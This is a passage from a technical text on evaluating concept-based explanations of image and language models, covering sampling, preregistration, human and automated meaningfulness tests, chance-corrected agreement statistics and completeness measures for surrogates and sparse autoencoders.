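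The published measures don't always detect an explanation that predicts a class too often. ICE compares the explanation's raw score with the model's only for each image's true class, but Kumar and Ahuja argue that a faithful explanation should match the model's outputs for every class. Yeh and colleagues also define a completeness score for single classes, which uses only that class's images. They reduce the problem by fitting one explanation to all classes together, but an explanation that predicted "squirrel" too often would still score well on squirrel images.

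Testing on other classes can also correct a concept's name. Yeh and colleagues found a concept that shows the head of a bobcat but also appears for lions, antelopes and gorillas. They describe it as a more rectangular type of head, which would be hard to guess from bobcats alone.

Test samples should include the model's mistakes whenever people will use the explanations to understand mistakes, as with the astronaut that a network classified as a shovel. The explanation's target is then the model's own prediction, even if it is wrong. Suppose an explanation reproduces the model's label for 90% of correctly classified images and 30% of misclassified ones. For the animal classifier, which is right 90% of the time, that gives 84% overall. Evaluators should report the two groups separately, because the overall score does not show that the explanation fails on most errors. Some tests have to leave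 errors out, such as ACE's removal test, which checks whether a correct prediction becomes wrong.

Shifted data, meaning inputs that differ from the model's usual ones, are necessary to support a claim that an explanation holds beyond the original dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets for this reason. For the animal classifier, night-time pictures from wildlife cameras would be a demanding choice. Evaluators should report the scores on shifted data separately from the main score, because a pooled score would depend on an arbitrary mix of the two kinds of data. They should also report the classifier's accuracy on the new pictures, since users may need to know if both the model and its explanation got worse.

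### Random, stratified and purposive samples

| Sample | How evaluators draw it | What it supports | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Every item has the same known chance of selection | Estimates for the whole dataset | Few or no rare cases |
| Stratified | Random draws within groups, such as classes or correct and wrong predictions | Estimates for each group, and for the whole after weighting | Forgetting the weights |
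| Purposive | Deliberate choice of cases with a certain property | Findings about those cases | Treating them as typical |

Random sampling is the right default for concepts, because an evaluator rarely knows in advance which groups of concepts matter. Stratified sampling is usually better for inputs. A random sample of 50 pictures would contain about five of the animal classifier's errors, too few to draw useful conclusions about them. If the evaluators had 3,000 held-out pictures, they could draw 200 of the roughly 300 errors and 200 correct predictions. The explanation above would reproduce 60% of the sampled labels, and weighting the two groups by their real shares would restore the overall figure of 84%.

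Grouping can also reduce noise. In Qiu's analysis of programming benchmarks, a score based on 40 random tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. Weighting the results so that easy, medium and hard tasks counted in their true proportions lowered the standard deviation to about 5.5.

Choosing items for their variety is closer to purposive sampling, and it may favour some metrics over others. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that choosing an SAE's training data at random better preserved its ability to reconstruct activations, while sampling for diversity often improved its automated interpretability score. The choice of test samples could have a similar effect, so evaluators should use the same sampling rule for every metric.

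### Fixing the choices in advance

The surest way to avoid picking the best results is to decide what to report before seeing any. For the animal classifier, the evaluators could proceed as follows:

1. Name one main score, the comparison it will decide and the smallest difference that would count.
2. Divide the held-out images into a tuning set and a scoring set, and leave the scoring set alone until every setting is final.
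3. Write down the sampling rule and the seeds, for example 20 images per class and seeds 0 to 9, and commit to reporting all ten runs.
4. Score every concept, including those that hardly ever activate and those that nobody can name.
5. Publish the full distribution of scores and illustrate the best, median and worst concepts. With 53 concepts, these have ranks 1, 27 and 53.
6. Draw the examples for each illustration by the same written rule.

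If there are too many concepts for people to rate, as with a large SAE, evaluators can score them all automatically and have people rate a random sample. They should also correct for the number of tests, because testing many concepts or layers produces false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that psychology responded to its own wave of false positives with such corrections and with preregistration, in which researchers file their plan before collecting data. It argues that interpretability research should build similar safeguards.

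A preregistered plan proves little if researchers had already run the experiments before filing it. This is a real danger with experiments on models, which take little time or money to repeat. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore provides a template for researchers to disclose their pilot tests, including how many versions they tried and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Evaluators of explanations could similarly list the layers, settings and seeds they had already run. Readers would still have to trust that the list was complete, but leaving out a run would make it a false statement.

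Plans also need to allow for failures and changes. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of how language models learn and lose rules during training, froze its predictions in version control and added later changes as dated amendments. It then listed each prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, and kept the last group separate. An evaluation of concepts needs the same third category, because dropping a concept that raters found impossible to judge would raise the average. Evaluations could also follow Chen in flagging every analysis done after looking at the data. One such analysis produced a rule for guessing from the marked words, with a balanced accuracy of 90.5%. Chen then froze the rule and ran a preregistered test on 500 new features, where it achieved 90.2%.

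### When hand-picked examples are useful

Hand-picked examples are still useful. A single case can refute a general claim or expose a bug, and someone who wants to know why a network detected a shovel on the moon needs to examine that case rather than a random sample. Unexpected findings also tend to start with someone browsing through concepts and noticing an odd one. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) argues for preregistration but exempts exploratory work, because the purpose of such work is to find out what is possible and suggest hypotheses. A later study should then test those hypotheses.

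Strict rules could discourage exploratory work. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) warns that preregistration might become a badge of honour, which would lead supervisors to steer students towards studies that confirm hypotheses. A journal or benchmark can reduce that risk by requiring a plan only for claims about how well a method works in general. For exploratory figures, a caption such as "chosen by the authors from 53 concepts as the clearest examples" would be enough.

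Bolukbasi and colleagues illustrated the illusion with a hand-picked example, Unit 221, which makes it easier to grasp than any percentage would. They then drew other units at random, hid the source of the sentences from the annotators, and added random directions and random sentences for comparison. They based their claim that the illusion is common in BERT on this second step.

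## Measuring meaningfulness

After sampling concepts and examples, evaluators can test whether people see a single, shared meaning in them. What the test measures depends heavily on the question and the wrong answers offered. People can't judge every concept in an explanation with thousands, so researchers have built automatic substitutes for human judgement from labelled images, word statistics and language models.

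### Spotting the odd image out

Ghorbani and colleagues ran two experiments on ACE's concepts, each with 30 participants. In the first, called intruder detection, participants looked at six images and picked the one that was conceptually different from the rest. After four practice questions, they answered 15 about concepts that ACE had discovered and 15 about hand-labelled concepts from Broden, in random order. They found the intruder in 99% of the questions about discovered concepts and 97% of those about hand-labelled ones, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

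This tests coherency rather than meaningfulness, because participants can pass it without understanding what they see. They can easily pick out one blue patch among five blurry brown ones, even if nobody can say what the brown patches show. The hand-labelled concepts had a meaning by design but scored no higher, perhaps because pictures of chairs look less alike than segments that an algorithm has grouped by similarity.

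These scores are also so close to 100% that a better method could not score much higher. The participants gave 450 answers about ACE, but these covered only 15 concepts, so testing more concepts would have told us more than recruiting more people.

Measures with the same name can test different things. In *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) also report "coherency", but they calculate it without participants, as the correlation between the concepts' importance scores and how closely the network's representation of each concept's segments matches its representation of the whole image.

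### Choosing and naming a concept

In the second experiment, participants saw two sets of four segments and chose the more meaningful one. One set came from a single ACE concept, and the other contained random segments from images of the same class. Participants chose the concept set 95.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The random set is a weak baseline. It might contain a scrap of sky, half a wheel, some road and a blurred edge, and almost any four similar segments would look more meaningful. The experiment therefore partly repeats the test of coherency. A harder comparison would use four segments that an algorithm had grouped by colour alone, or four that lie far along a random direction in the layer. Random directions would be a demanding baseline because Bolukbasi and colleagues found that annotators saw patterns in them as often as in BERT's real units.

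Participants then used one word to describe the set they had chosen, which comes closer to testing meaning. On average, 56% gave the most common word or a synonym of it, and 77% gave one of the two most common words.

These percentages depend on which words count as synonyms. For one concept, 19 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", so the leading answer had 63% of the votes. If the experimenters had treated a face as part of a person, it would have had 90%. The leading answer's share also overstates how often two participants agree. With "person" and "face" counted separately, and if the other three participants each wrote something different, two participants picked at random would have matched 46% of the time. Evaluators should write the rule for synonyms in advance, or have it applied by someone who doesn't know which method produced the concept.

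Even perfect agreement on a word would not show that the model uses that meaning. If all 30 people call a set of segments "wheel" because that is what they notice, the network might still be responding to dark curves or to the strip of asphalt under each tyre. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, draw a similar distinction for classifiers trained on a model's activations, which can detect information that the model doesn't use.

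### Shapes with a known answer

Yeh and colleagues used a synthetic dataset to test this gap between agreement and correctness. Each image contained up to 15 kinds of shape, but only five of the 15 kinds affected the labels the network learned to predict. Five methods each extracted five concepts. For every concept, participants looked at the ten image patches closest to it and chose the most common and coherent shape from a list of all 15.

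The 20 participants were graduate students who knew some machine learning. Each judged two randomly chosen methods, so eight people judged each method. The researchers counted how many of the five relevant shapes a participant named at least once. For example, if shapes 1 to 5 were relevant, a participant who answered 1, 2, 5, 7 and 5 had three correct concepts. The researchers also counted how many of a participant's answers matched the most common answer to the same question.

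| Method | Correct concepts, out of 5 | Agreed concepts, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, with square patches | 3.0 | 4.625 |
| ACE, with its usual segments | 2.75 | 4.75 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.875 | 4.375 |
| k-means clustering | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With ACE's usual segments, participants agreed almost completely but named barely half of the shapes that mattered. With square patches, all eight participants had three correct concepts, so a larger group would probably have given the same result. Measuring only agreement would have shown little difference between the methods.

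Yeh and colleagues give three reasons for the other methods' errors. Some concepts, including two of ACE's, repeated a shape that another concept already showed. Some mixed shapes, such as one from principal component analysis that showed two shapes in all ten patches. Others showed a shape that had no effect on the labels. Only the mixed concepts are a failure of meaningfulness. The other two problems make the explanation less complete because they leave out relevant shapes.

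Random choices would score above zero in both columns. Someone choosing shapes at random would have about 1.5 correct concepts. Eight people choosing at random would agree with the most common answer on about 1.3 of the five, because each person's own vote helps decide which answer is most common. All five methods score far above both levels. But the study provides little evidence of how often people would agree on photographs, where concepts are less distinct and nobody can supply a list of 15 possible answers.

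### Scoring a label by overlap

Network Dissection avoids new human judgements by reusing regions that people have already labelled. As described earlier, it marks the 0.5% of image positions where a unit is most active, and a label needs an overlap score above 0.04. If M is the marked region and L is the region labelled with a concept, the score is

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|,

or "intersection over union". Zhou and colleagues take the sums over all images with at least one label of the same type as the concept, such as a texture or an object.

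Suppose the images contain a million pixels, so the unit marks 5,000 of them. Horses cover 10,000 pixels, and 1,500 of these are among the marked ones. The union is 5,000 + 10,000 − 1,500 = 13,500 pixels, so the score is 1,500 / 13,500, or about 0.11. The unit easily counts as a horse detector, although 70% of the area it marks is outside the horses and it misses 85% of the horse area.

The fixed activation threshold also penalises very common concepts. If a concept covers more than 12.5% of the area, even a unit that marks only that concept can't pass, because 0.5 / 12.5 = 0.04. Given this and the earlier problem with rare concepts, a label's score depends partly on how much of the dataset the concept covers.

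Gaps in Broden's vocabulary cause a different kind of error. It has 584 object classes but only 47 textures. For example, a unit that people described as "horizontal lines" was labelled "crosswalk". In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 39% of the automatic texture labels and 96% of those written by people.

Oikarinen and colleagues found a similar problem when they scored descriptions by how well the descriptions predicted a unit's activations. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Network Dissection's labels had an average correlation of 0.12, half that of the best method limited to one concept per unit. They suspect that Broden lacks the animal species needed to describe such a model, and that Network Dissection might do better on lower layers or scene classifiers. Broden would probably also lack species needed to describe an animal classifier with 50 classes, so evaluators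 should have people look at a random sample of that classifier's unlabelled units before calling them meaningless.

Free-form names aren't limited to a fixed vocabulary, but they can be too narrow for the concepts they label. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes a news concept named "Oil". Some of the phrases behind it mentioned oil and prices, but its examples also covered welfare protests, power shortages and the collapse of an airport building.

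### Word statistics and language models

For text, the simplest automatic substitute measures how similar a concept's strongest examples are to each other. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, collect the ten tokens that activate a concept most strongly. They also collect the context words whose removal changes that activation most. They then compare these words in pairs, using four measures:

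- UCI is the logarithm of how often two words occur together, divided by how often they would do so if they were unrelated.
- UMass is the logarithm of how often one word occurs in texts that contain the other.
- EmbDist is the distance between the words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them inside a language model, with a minus sign so that higher is better.
- EmbCos is the cosine similarity of the same embeddings.

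The choice of metric matters even for an obvious concept. One SAE feature responded to words such as "north", "west" and "southern". EmbCos ranked it first among 200 concepts, but UCI ranked it 172nd because a text that mentions one direction often mentions no other.

All four measures reward similarity, so, like intruder detection, they measure something closer to coherency than to meaningfulness. The embeddings also come from the model under study, so if that model represents two unrelated words similarly, a concept that combines them will score well even if it puzzles people. Still, EmbCos followed the ratings of three human judges about as closely as a score from GPT-4 did, and it takes very little compute.

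Li and colleagues report that the GPT-4 score costs about $1 per concept, so they used it on only 200 concepts. At that price, scoring a dictionary of 65,000 SAE features would cost $65,000. They also report that, for one concept, human raters can cover fewer than 20 samples, a language model fewer than 100, and word similarity more than 2,000.

The GPT-4 score is an example of simulation. One language model reads a concept's strongest examples and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict how active the concept is on each token, and the score measures how well these predictions match the real activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) later introduced two simpler tasks, detection and fuzzing. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compared detection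 and fuzzing with simulation and a fourth score, purity.

| Test | What the language model does | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on every token from a description | 0 |
| Detection | Decides from a description whether a text activates the concept | 0.5 |
| Fuzzing | Decides from a description whether the marked tokens are the right ones | 0.5 |
| Purity | Judges how well texts fit a description, to see whether those that fit have the highest activations | The share of texts that fit |
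| Intruder detection | Finds the one text of five that doesn't activate the concept, without a description | 0.2 |

Comparing a description's scores on two of these tests can show what is wrong with it. Paulo and colleagues note that a description that names the right tokens but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and poorly on detection. These tests also need less computation than simulation. They put the cost of writing descriptions for a million features with an open model at $200, excluding scoring.

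The first four tests score the concept and its description together, so a clear concept with a clumsy description gets a low score. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, therefore went back to intruder detection. They showed four texts that activate an SAE feature and one intruder that activates only other features, and marked the same number of tokens in each so that no one could find the intruder by counting them. They took the test themselves on 56 features and found the intruder 65% of the time, or 78% when the four texts came from the feature's strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features correlated with theirs at 0.85.

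A language model's score should come with a measure of how much people agree with each other on the same question. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had classified texts. Agreement between people and models was lower in the studies where people agreed less with each other. Low agreement with human raters may therefore mean that the question is unclear, which switching to another model wouldn't fix.

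### Correcting for chance

Percentages from tests with different numbers of options are not comparable. The usual correction for guessing is

(score − chance) / (1 − chance),

which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score.

| Test | Raw score | Chance | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, intruder among six images | 99% | 17% | 0.99 |
| ACE, concept or random segments | 95.6% | 50% | 0.91 |
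| SAE features, intruder among five texts | 65% | 20% | 0.56 |

The correction accounts for the number of options but not for their difficulty. The value in the last row may be lower because texts are harder to compare than pictures, or because the intruders were harder to spot, so the lower value isn't evidence that SAEs find worse concepts than ACE.

Agreement between raters needs a similar correction, because two people who say "yes" to almost everything will agree most of the time. Suppose two raters decide whether each of 50 concepts has one clear meaning. Both say yes to 40 concepts and both say no to 2. Of the remaining 8, each rater says yes to 4. Cohen's kappa, the standard statistic for two raters, takes three steps:

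1. The raters agree on 42 of 50 concepts, or 84%.
2. Each says yes to 44 concepts, or 88%. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.4% of the time and both would say no 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.4% of the time. They would agree 78.9% of the time by chance.
3. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) = 0.24.

The 84% agreement is only slightly better than chance. If each rater had said yes to half of the concepts and they had still agreed on 42, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68. Kappa therefore depends on the mix of concepts as well as on the raters. Evaluators can add sets of random segments to give raters something to reject, but they need to add the same number for every method. They should also publish the raw counts so that readers can see why a kappa is low.

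Correcting for chance agreement is also useful when raters name concepts in their own words. Raters might write "fur" for half of an animal classifier's concepts. They would often agree, but their answers would give little information about any one concept. Kappa accounts for this because a word that raters use often raises the agreement expected by chance.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing answers and ordered scales. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86 for its own method and 0.59 for a clustering method. The difference is large but rests on only 19 sentences. *Gated Concept Adapters* applies the statistic to three automated checks of the same concept names. For decisions with four possible outcomes, kappa ranged from 0.35 to 0.56. These figures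 measure how repeatable the automated checks are, so even a high value would not show that people understand the names.

### What to fix before the test

Evaluators should first decide exactly what to ask people. Ratings are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Elisha and colleagues asked people to rate sets of concepts from ten ImageNet classes on a ten-point scale, and the average meaningfulness rating was 7.9. Without ratings of random or competing sets on the same scale, nobody can tell whether that is high. Raters also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. Li and colleagues' judges mostly gave scores from 2 to 4 out of 5, which made the methods look more alike. Evaluators can avoid both problems by asking a question with a right answer, then asking people to name the concept in their own words. The naming step should allow "no shared meaning" as an answer, because otherwise people will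 invent a meaning.

The rule for choosing distractors (the wrong options) matters just as much. In a variant of their test, Paulo and Belrose used five texts that all activated the same feature, but took the intruder from a different part of that feature's activation range. Llama 3.1 70B identified a weak example among four strong ones 51% of the time, but a strong example among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. For the animal classifier, a picture of grass is an easy intruder among oval heads with large round eyes, while a more rectangular head is a hard one. Taking intruders from the most similar other concept would keep scores away from 100%, if near-duplicates have already been removed.

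The number of raters needed depends on how often they make mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues found that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer 13% of the time, even for clear concepts such as "lizard". Suppose a concept appears in 1% of images and the workers' errors are independent. If two workers both report the concept in an image, it is there only 31% of the time. If three workers all report it, it is there 75% of the time. Even so, with a budget of about $0.70 per description, the researchers chose to have two workers label each of 90 images. They combined the answers with a formula that accounts for the error rate and the concept's rarity. Their study of 1,000 descriptions cost $720.

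Intruder detection needs more answers if evaluators want to judge each concept separately. With six images and ten answers per concept, they could require five correct answers, which people who guess would reach about 1.5% of the time. If people chose between two sets instead, evaluators would have to require nine correct answers out of ten for similar protection against guessing, which leaves less room for occasional mistakes.

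Ten answers for each of the animal classifier's 53 concepts would make 530 answers, and a second round with 53 random directions would provide a demanding baseline. Every answer should use a fresh draw of examples, so that a concept's score doesn't depend on one lucky set of pictures. If a language model replaces the raters, the evaluators should also follow the reporting checklist from van der Ben and colleagues, which covers the text collection, the number of examples and how they were selected, the number of random draws, the model that wrote the descriptions, and at least one measure of stability. Van der Ben and colleagues found that such choices affect scores more than the design of the SAE does.

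The evidence supports requiring a fixed question, a written rule for choosing distractors, a stated chance level and an agreement statistic with its raw counts. It doesn't yet support setting a universal number of raters or a minimum kappa, so evaluators should choose these after a pilot and report them.

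## Measuring completeness

An explanation can leave out half of what the model uses, even when people agree on what each of its concepts means. Completeness measures test for such gaps by using a function, called a surrogate, to predict the model's output from the concept scores alone. Researchers disagree mainly about how powerful the surrogate should be, because a powerful one can make the concepts seem more complete than they are.

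### The score, term by term

Yeh and colleagues calculate their completeness score in four steps:

1. Compute the concept scores. At each position in the picture, scale the activation vector to length one and multiply it by each concept vector. Products below a threshold β become zero, because a low product means only that the concept is absent. At the VGG-16 layer from the earlier example, ten concepts reduce 25,088 activations to 490 scores.
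2. Map the scores back to activations. The definition asks for the best possible map, g. In practice, Yeh and colleagues train a small network with 500 hidden units to do this.
3. Measure accuracy. Feed the rebuilt activations into the unchanged second half of the model and count how often the resulting label is correct.
4. Correct for chance, so that guessing scores 0 and matching the model's accuracy scores 1.

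The last step gives

completeness = (accuracy from concepts − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance).

The animal classifier is 90% accurate, and chance accuracy is 2% because its 50 classes are equally common. If the labels predicted from the concept scores are correct for 740 of the 1,000 test images, completeness is (0.74 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.82.

The correction matters most when there are few classes. Without it, a useless explanation of a two-class model with 90% accuracy would score 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56. Yeh and colleagues found that four concepts had a completeness of 0.97 for a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. If chance was 50%, the concepts alone gave an accuracy of about 88.8%, compared with the model's 90%.

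Random guessing is too low a baseline if the classes are unbalanced. Suppose 80% of the reviews were positive. A map that ignored the concepts and always rebuilt the activations of a typical positive review would be right 80% of the time. With a baseline of 50%, its completeness would be 0.75. The baseline should therefore be the accuracy of always choosing the most common class.

The score also compares the explanation with the true labels rather than the model's predictions. In the animal example, the model labels about 900 images correctly and the explanation about 740, but these may not be the same images. Depending on the overlap, the two could give the same label for between 64% and 84% of the images. An explanation is supposed to account for the model's mistakes too, so evaluators should report the percentage of matching labels next to the completeness score.

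Yeh and colleagues keep the second half of the model instead of training a new network to go straight from concept scores to labels. They do so because the completeness score then depends on the model they want to explain, and because training only the map takes much less computation. The form of the map is still a free choice. A conference reviewer objected that the paper hardly discussed how the results depend on this choice, or on the layer, the threshold and the number of concepts, but found the reply convincing. In the published paper, Yeh and colleagues still test the threshold β only on synthetic data, where completeness stayed above 0.93 for values from 0 to 0.3.

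Their own method had the highest completeness of those they compared, on both the synthetic shapes and the animal photographs. This was expected, because the method trains the concepts and the map together to maximise an approximation of the score. When they removed that part of the training, completeness was much lower.

### When one missing concept takes the score to zero

Completeness measures how much of the model's accuracy above guessing can be recovered from the concepts, so a score of 0.82 does not mean "82% of the concepts". In Yeh and colleagues' earlier example, the model outputs whether an odd number of its features are on (XOR). Suppose there are three features, each on half of the time, independently of the others. If the first is known to be on and the second off, the answer is "odd" when the third is off and "even" when it is on. These are equally likely, so the accuracy is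 50%, the same as guessing, and completeness is (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0. Adding the third feature raises it to 1.

Another reviewer called this example pathological, because a subset of concepts usually carries some information. A model that reports whether most of its three features are on is closer to the usual case:

| Features known | Completeness for "an odd number are on" | Completeness for "most are on" |
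|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two | 0 | 0.5 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |

The best guess about the majority is right 75% of the time when one feature is known. When two are known, the guess is always right if they match and right half the time if they differ, which again averages 75%. The second feature is informative because it shows when the guess can be trusted, but it doesn't raise the completeness score, which counts only correct labels.

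A low score can therefore mean that one essential concept is missing or that most are, and adding concepts one at a time may not reveal which. For the same reason, the gain from adding a concept depends on which others are present. ConceptSHAP, Yeh and colleagues' measure of importance, accounts for this by averaging the gain over many combinations of concepts.

### Rebuilding the activations without a trained map

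Zhang and colleagues need no trained map in ICE, because the product of their concept scores and concept directions already approximates the activations. They run the second half of the model on this product and compare the result with the original output in two ways:

- Label agreement is the share of images for which the original and rebuilt activations lead to the same label. It doesn't matter whether that label is correct.
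- Relative error is the sum of the absolute differences between the two raw scores for the true class, divided by the sum of the model's own scores.

They tested this at the last convolutional stage of two ResNet-50 networks, one that recognises the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and one that recognises 200 bird species. For each class, they extracted between 5 and 50 concepts with three techniques. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, gave the best results on both measures. Non-negative factorisation was nearly as good but fell further behind as the number of concepts grew. Clustering was worst, because it records only which cluster each position belongs to.

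They recommend non-negative factorisation because people found its concepts easier to interpret, although principal component analysis was the most complete technique. Yeh and colleagues take a similar view of principal component analysis. They prove that it maximises a version of their completeness score if the model fits the labels perfectly and the second half of the model preserves distances between activations. They consider these conditions extremely strict, and they add that nothing in the technique encourages concepts that people can understand.

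Even relative error has more than one definition. Kumar and Ahuja, who include ICE's measure in their comparison, divide the error by the model's score for each image and then average the results. Suppose the model's scores for two images are 10 and 0.1, and the explanation's are 9 and 1.1. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives 2 / 10.1, or about 0.2. Kumar and Ahuja's gives the average of 0.1 and 10, which is 5.05. One image with a score near zero can dominate Kumar and Ahuja's average, so a report needs to include the formula as well as the metric's name.

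### The same idea in sparse autoencoders

SAE researchers also replace a layer's activations with a reconstruction and run the rest of the model. Loss recovered, the measure used in SAEBench, has the same form as the completeness score, but a score of zero means the model performs as it would with every activation at the layer set to zero. The model performs so badly in that condition that the score in the earlier example was 0.9, even though the SAE had increased the model's prediction error by half, from 2 to 3.

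Loss recovered also looks only at the probability of the word that actually comes next. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) reports a second score that compares all the probabilities:

score = 1 − D(model, SAE) / D(model, zeros).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. To calculate D(p, q), we multiply each probability p by the logarithm of p / q and add the results. Suppose there are three possible next tokens and the first is the correct one:

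| Source of the prediction | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| With the SAE's reconstruction | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| With zeros | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Loss recovered is 1 for this token, because the SAE preserves the probability of the correct answer. The divergence is 0.42 for the SAE and 1.15 for zeros, so the score based on divergence is only 0.64. Someone who wants to explain the model's behaviour, including the other tokens to which it assigns high probability, needs the divergence-based score.

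Good reconstruction is also limited evidence that an SAE has found the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, although their reconstructions explained 71% of the variance in the activations. These three designs found almost only the most common features, which contribute most to the variance.

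Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of a real language model, requiring the feature directions to stay close to random starting points. One of these SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the same design without the restriction. When they fixed the directions completely, the figure fell to 58%. The unrestricted SAEs reconstructed the activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons, so reconstruction scores do differ between the two. But to interpret a score of 79%, readers need to know that nearly random directions can reach it.

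Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient. Results in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) support this view. SAEs trained to preserve the model's output had prediction errors similar to those of other SAEs but did notably worse on several SAEBench metrics, including absorption.

### Testing the measures on a perfect and a random explanation

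Nobody knows the true completeness of an explanation for an ordinary model, so it is hard to tell whether a measure works. Kumar and Ahuja avoided this problem by constructing explanations whose order of completeness they knew in advance. They explained the final layer of a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into the 101 object classes of Caltech-101. This layer scores each class by multiplying the activations by that class's weight vector and adding a constant.

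In the perfect explanation, each class has one concept. Its direction is the class's weight vector scaled to length one, and its importance is the original length of that vector. Multiplying the two restores the weights exactly, so the explanation is equivalent to the model. The second explanation keeps the directions but replaces the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1. The third also randomises the directions. The score from a sound measure should get worse, or at least not improve, from each explanation to the next.

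The table shows the results, averaged over ten random seeds. Each cell gives the label agreement and then the probability error, which ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the worst possible match. The last column is Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF.

| Explanation | Trained map (after Yeh and colleagues) | Reconstruction (after ICE) | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 |
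| Random importances | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 |
| Random directions and importances | 97.6%, 0.125 | 3.3%, 0.882 | 1.3%, 0.883 |

The trained map reverses the correct ranking. It agrees with the model on 9.0% of images when given the perfect explanation and on 97.6% when given random directions.

This is a serious warning about trained surrogates, but it doesn't quite test the score that Yeh and colleagues defined. Their map receives all the concept scores together. According to the supplement to Kumar and Ahuja's paper, the map in this experiment calculates each class's output from that class's concepts alone, here a single number. The supplement also describes training the map on the model's predicted probabilities, while Yeh and colleagues train theirs on the true labels.

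Even so, a map that handles the perfect explanation should exist. It would multiply the number it receives by one fixed vector whose projection onto every class direction is 1. The layer has 2,048 units and there are only 101 classes, so such a vector exists unless some class directions are linear combinations of others. The 9.0% therefore appears to result from a training failure. One reason may be the starting learning rate of 0.1, which is a hundred times the optimiser's usual default. The definition of completeness uses the best possible map, but evaluators can measure only the best map they manage to train, which in this experiment appears to have been much worse.

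The reversal also depends on how the map was trained. When it was trained to minimise the differences between raw class scores instead, label agreement was 6.1% for both the perfect and the fully random explanation. That version also fails, but it doesn't score random concepts higher.

ICE's reconstruction handles both extremes correctly. Its score does not change when the importances are random, because it does not use them. Kumar and Ahuja count this as a failure, because the importances are part of the explanation and unfaithful ones would leave the score unchanged. But neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yeh and colleagues designed these measures to test importances. Scoring the concepts separately also makes it easier to tell which part of an explanation is wrong. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), which reconstructs eight ways of measuring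 faithfulness, argues that the term does not settle such choices. Evaluators should therefore state whether their score covers the importances.

### What a trained map can learn by itself

Random directions led to the right label 97.6% of the time, but the other results suggest that the map learned to pick the winning class and little else. The raw class scores were wrong by 168 on average, compared with about 3 for an explanation that carries no information, and the ranking of the classes was almost unrelated to the model's. One plausible mechanism is that images of the same class have similar activations, so their values fall within a narrow range along almost any direction. A flexible map can learn to label values between, say, 1.2 and 1.4 on the zebra direction as "zebra", even if that direction has nothing to do with zebras.

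A map that receives many scores at once can work even more simply, by recovering the layer's activations from them. For example, a layer with two units might be scored along two arbitrary directions, (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). A picture with activations (2, 1) then has scores of 2 and 2. The second score is the first activation. Subtracting 0.6 × 2 from the first score and dividing by 0.8 gives the second activation, 1. The second half of the model then computes its usual output from the recovered activations. Any two directions that aren't parallel would work.

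Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. A layer may have thousands of units, but its activations often vary in far fewer independent ways. If they lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, m random directions are almost certainly enough to recover them exactly. The thresholding in Yeh and colleagues' score discards some of the information this recovery needs, but probably not enough to stop random concepts from scoring highly.

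Their experiments use a type of concept bottleneck model in which a newly trained classifier predicts the class from concept scores. These models' scores therefore aren't comparable with those of explanations, but the problem with training is the same. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random directions. Models with meaningful concepts were only marginally more accurate than models with the same number of random directions.

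On the synthetic Elements images, where the correct concepts are known, Schmalwasser and colleagues could also replace the trained classifier with a fixed rule that maps the true concepts to the 36 classes:

| How the concept vectors were learned | Accuracy at detecting the concepts | Accuracy with a trained classifier | Accuracy with the correct fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| From images like those in the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
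| From visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| From labels assigned by an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

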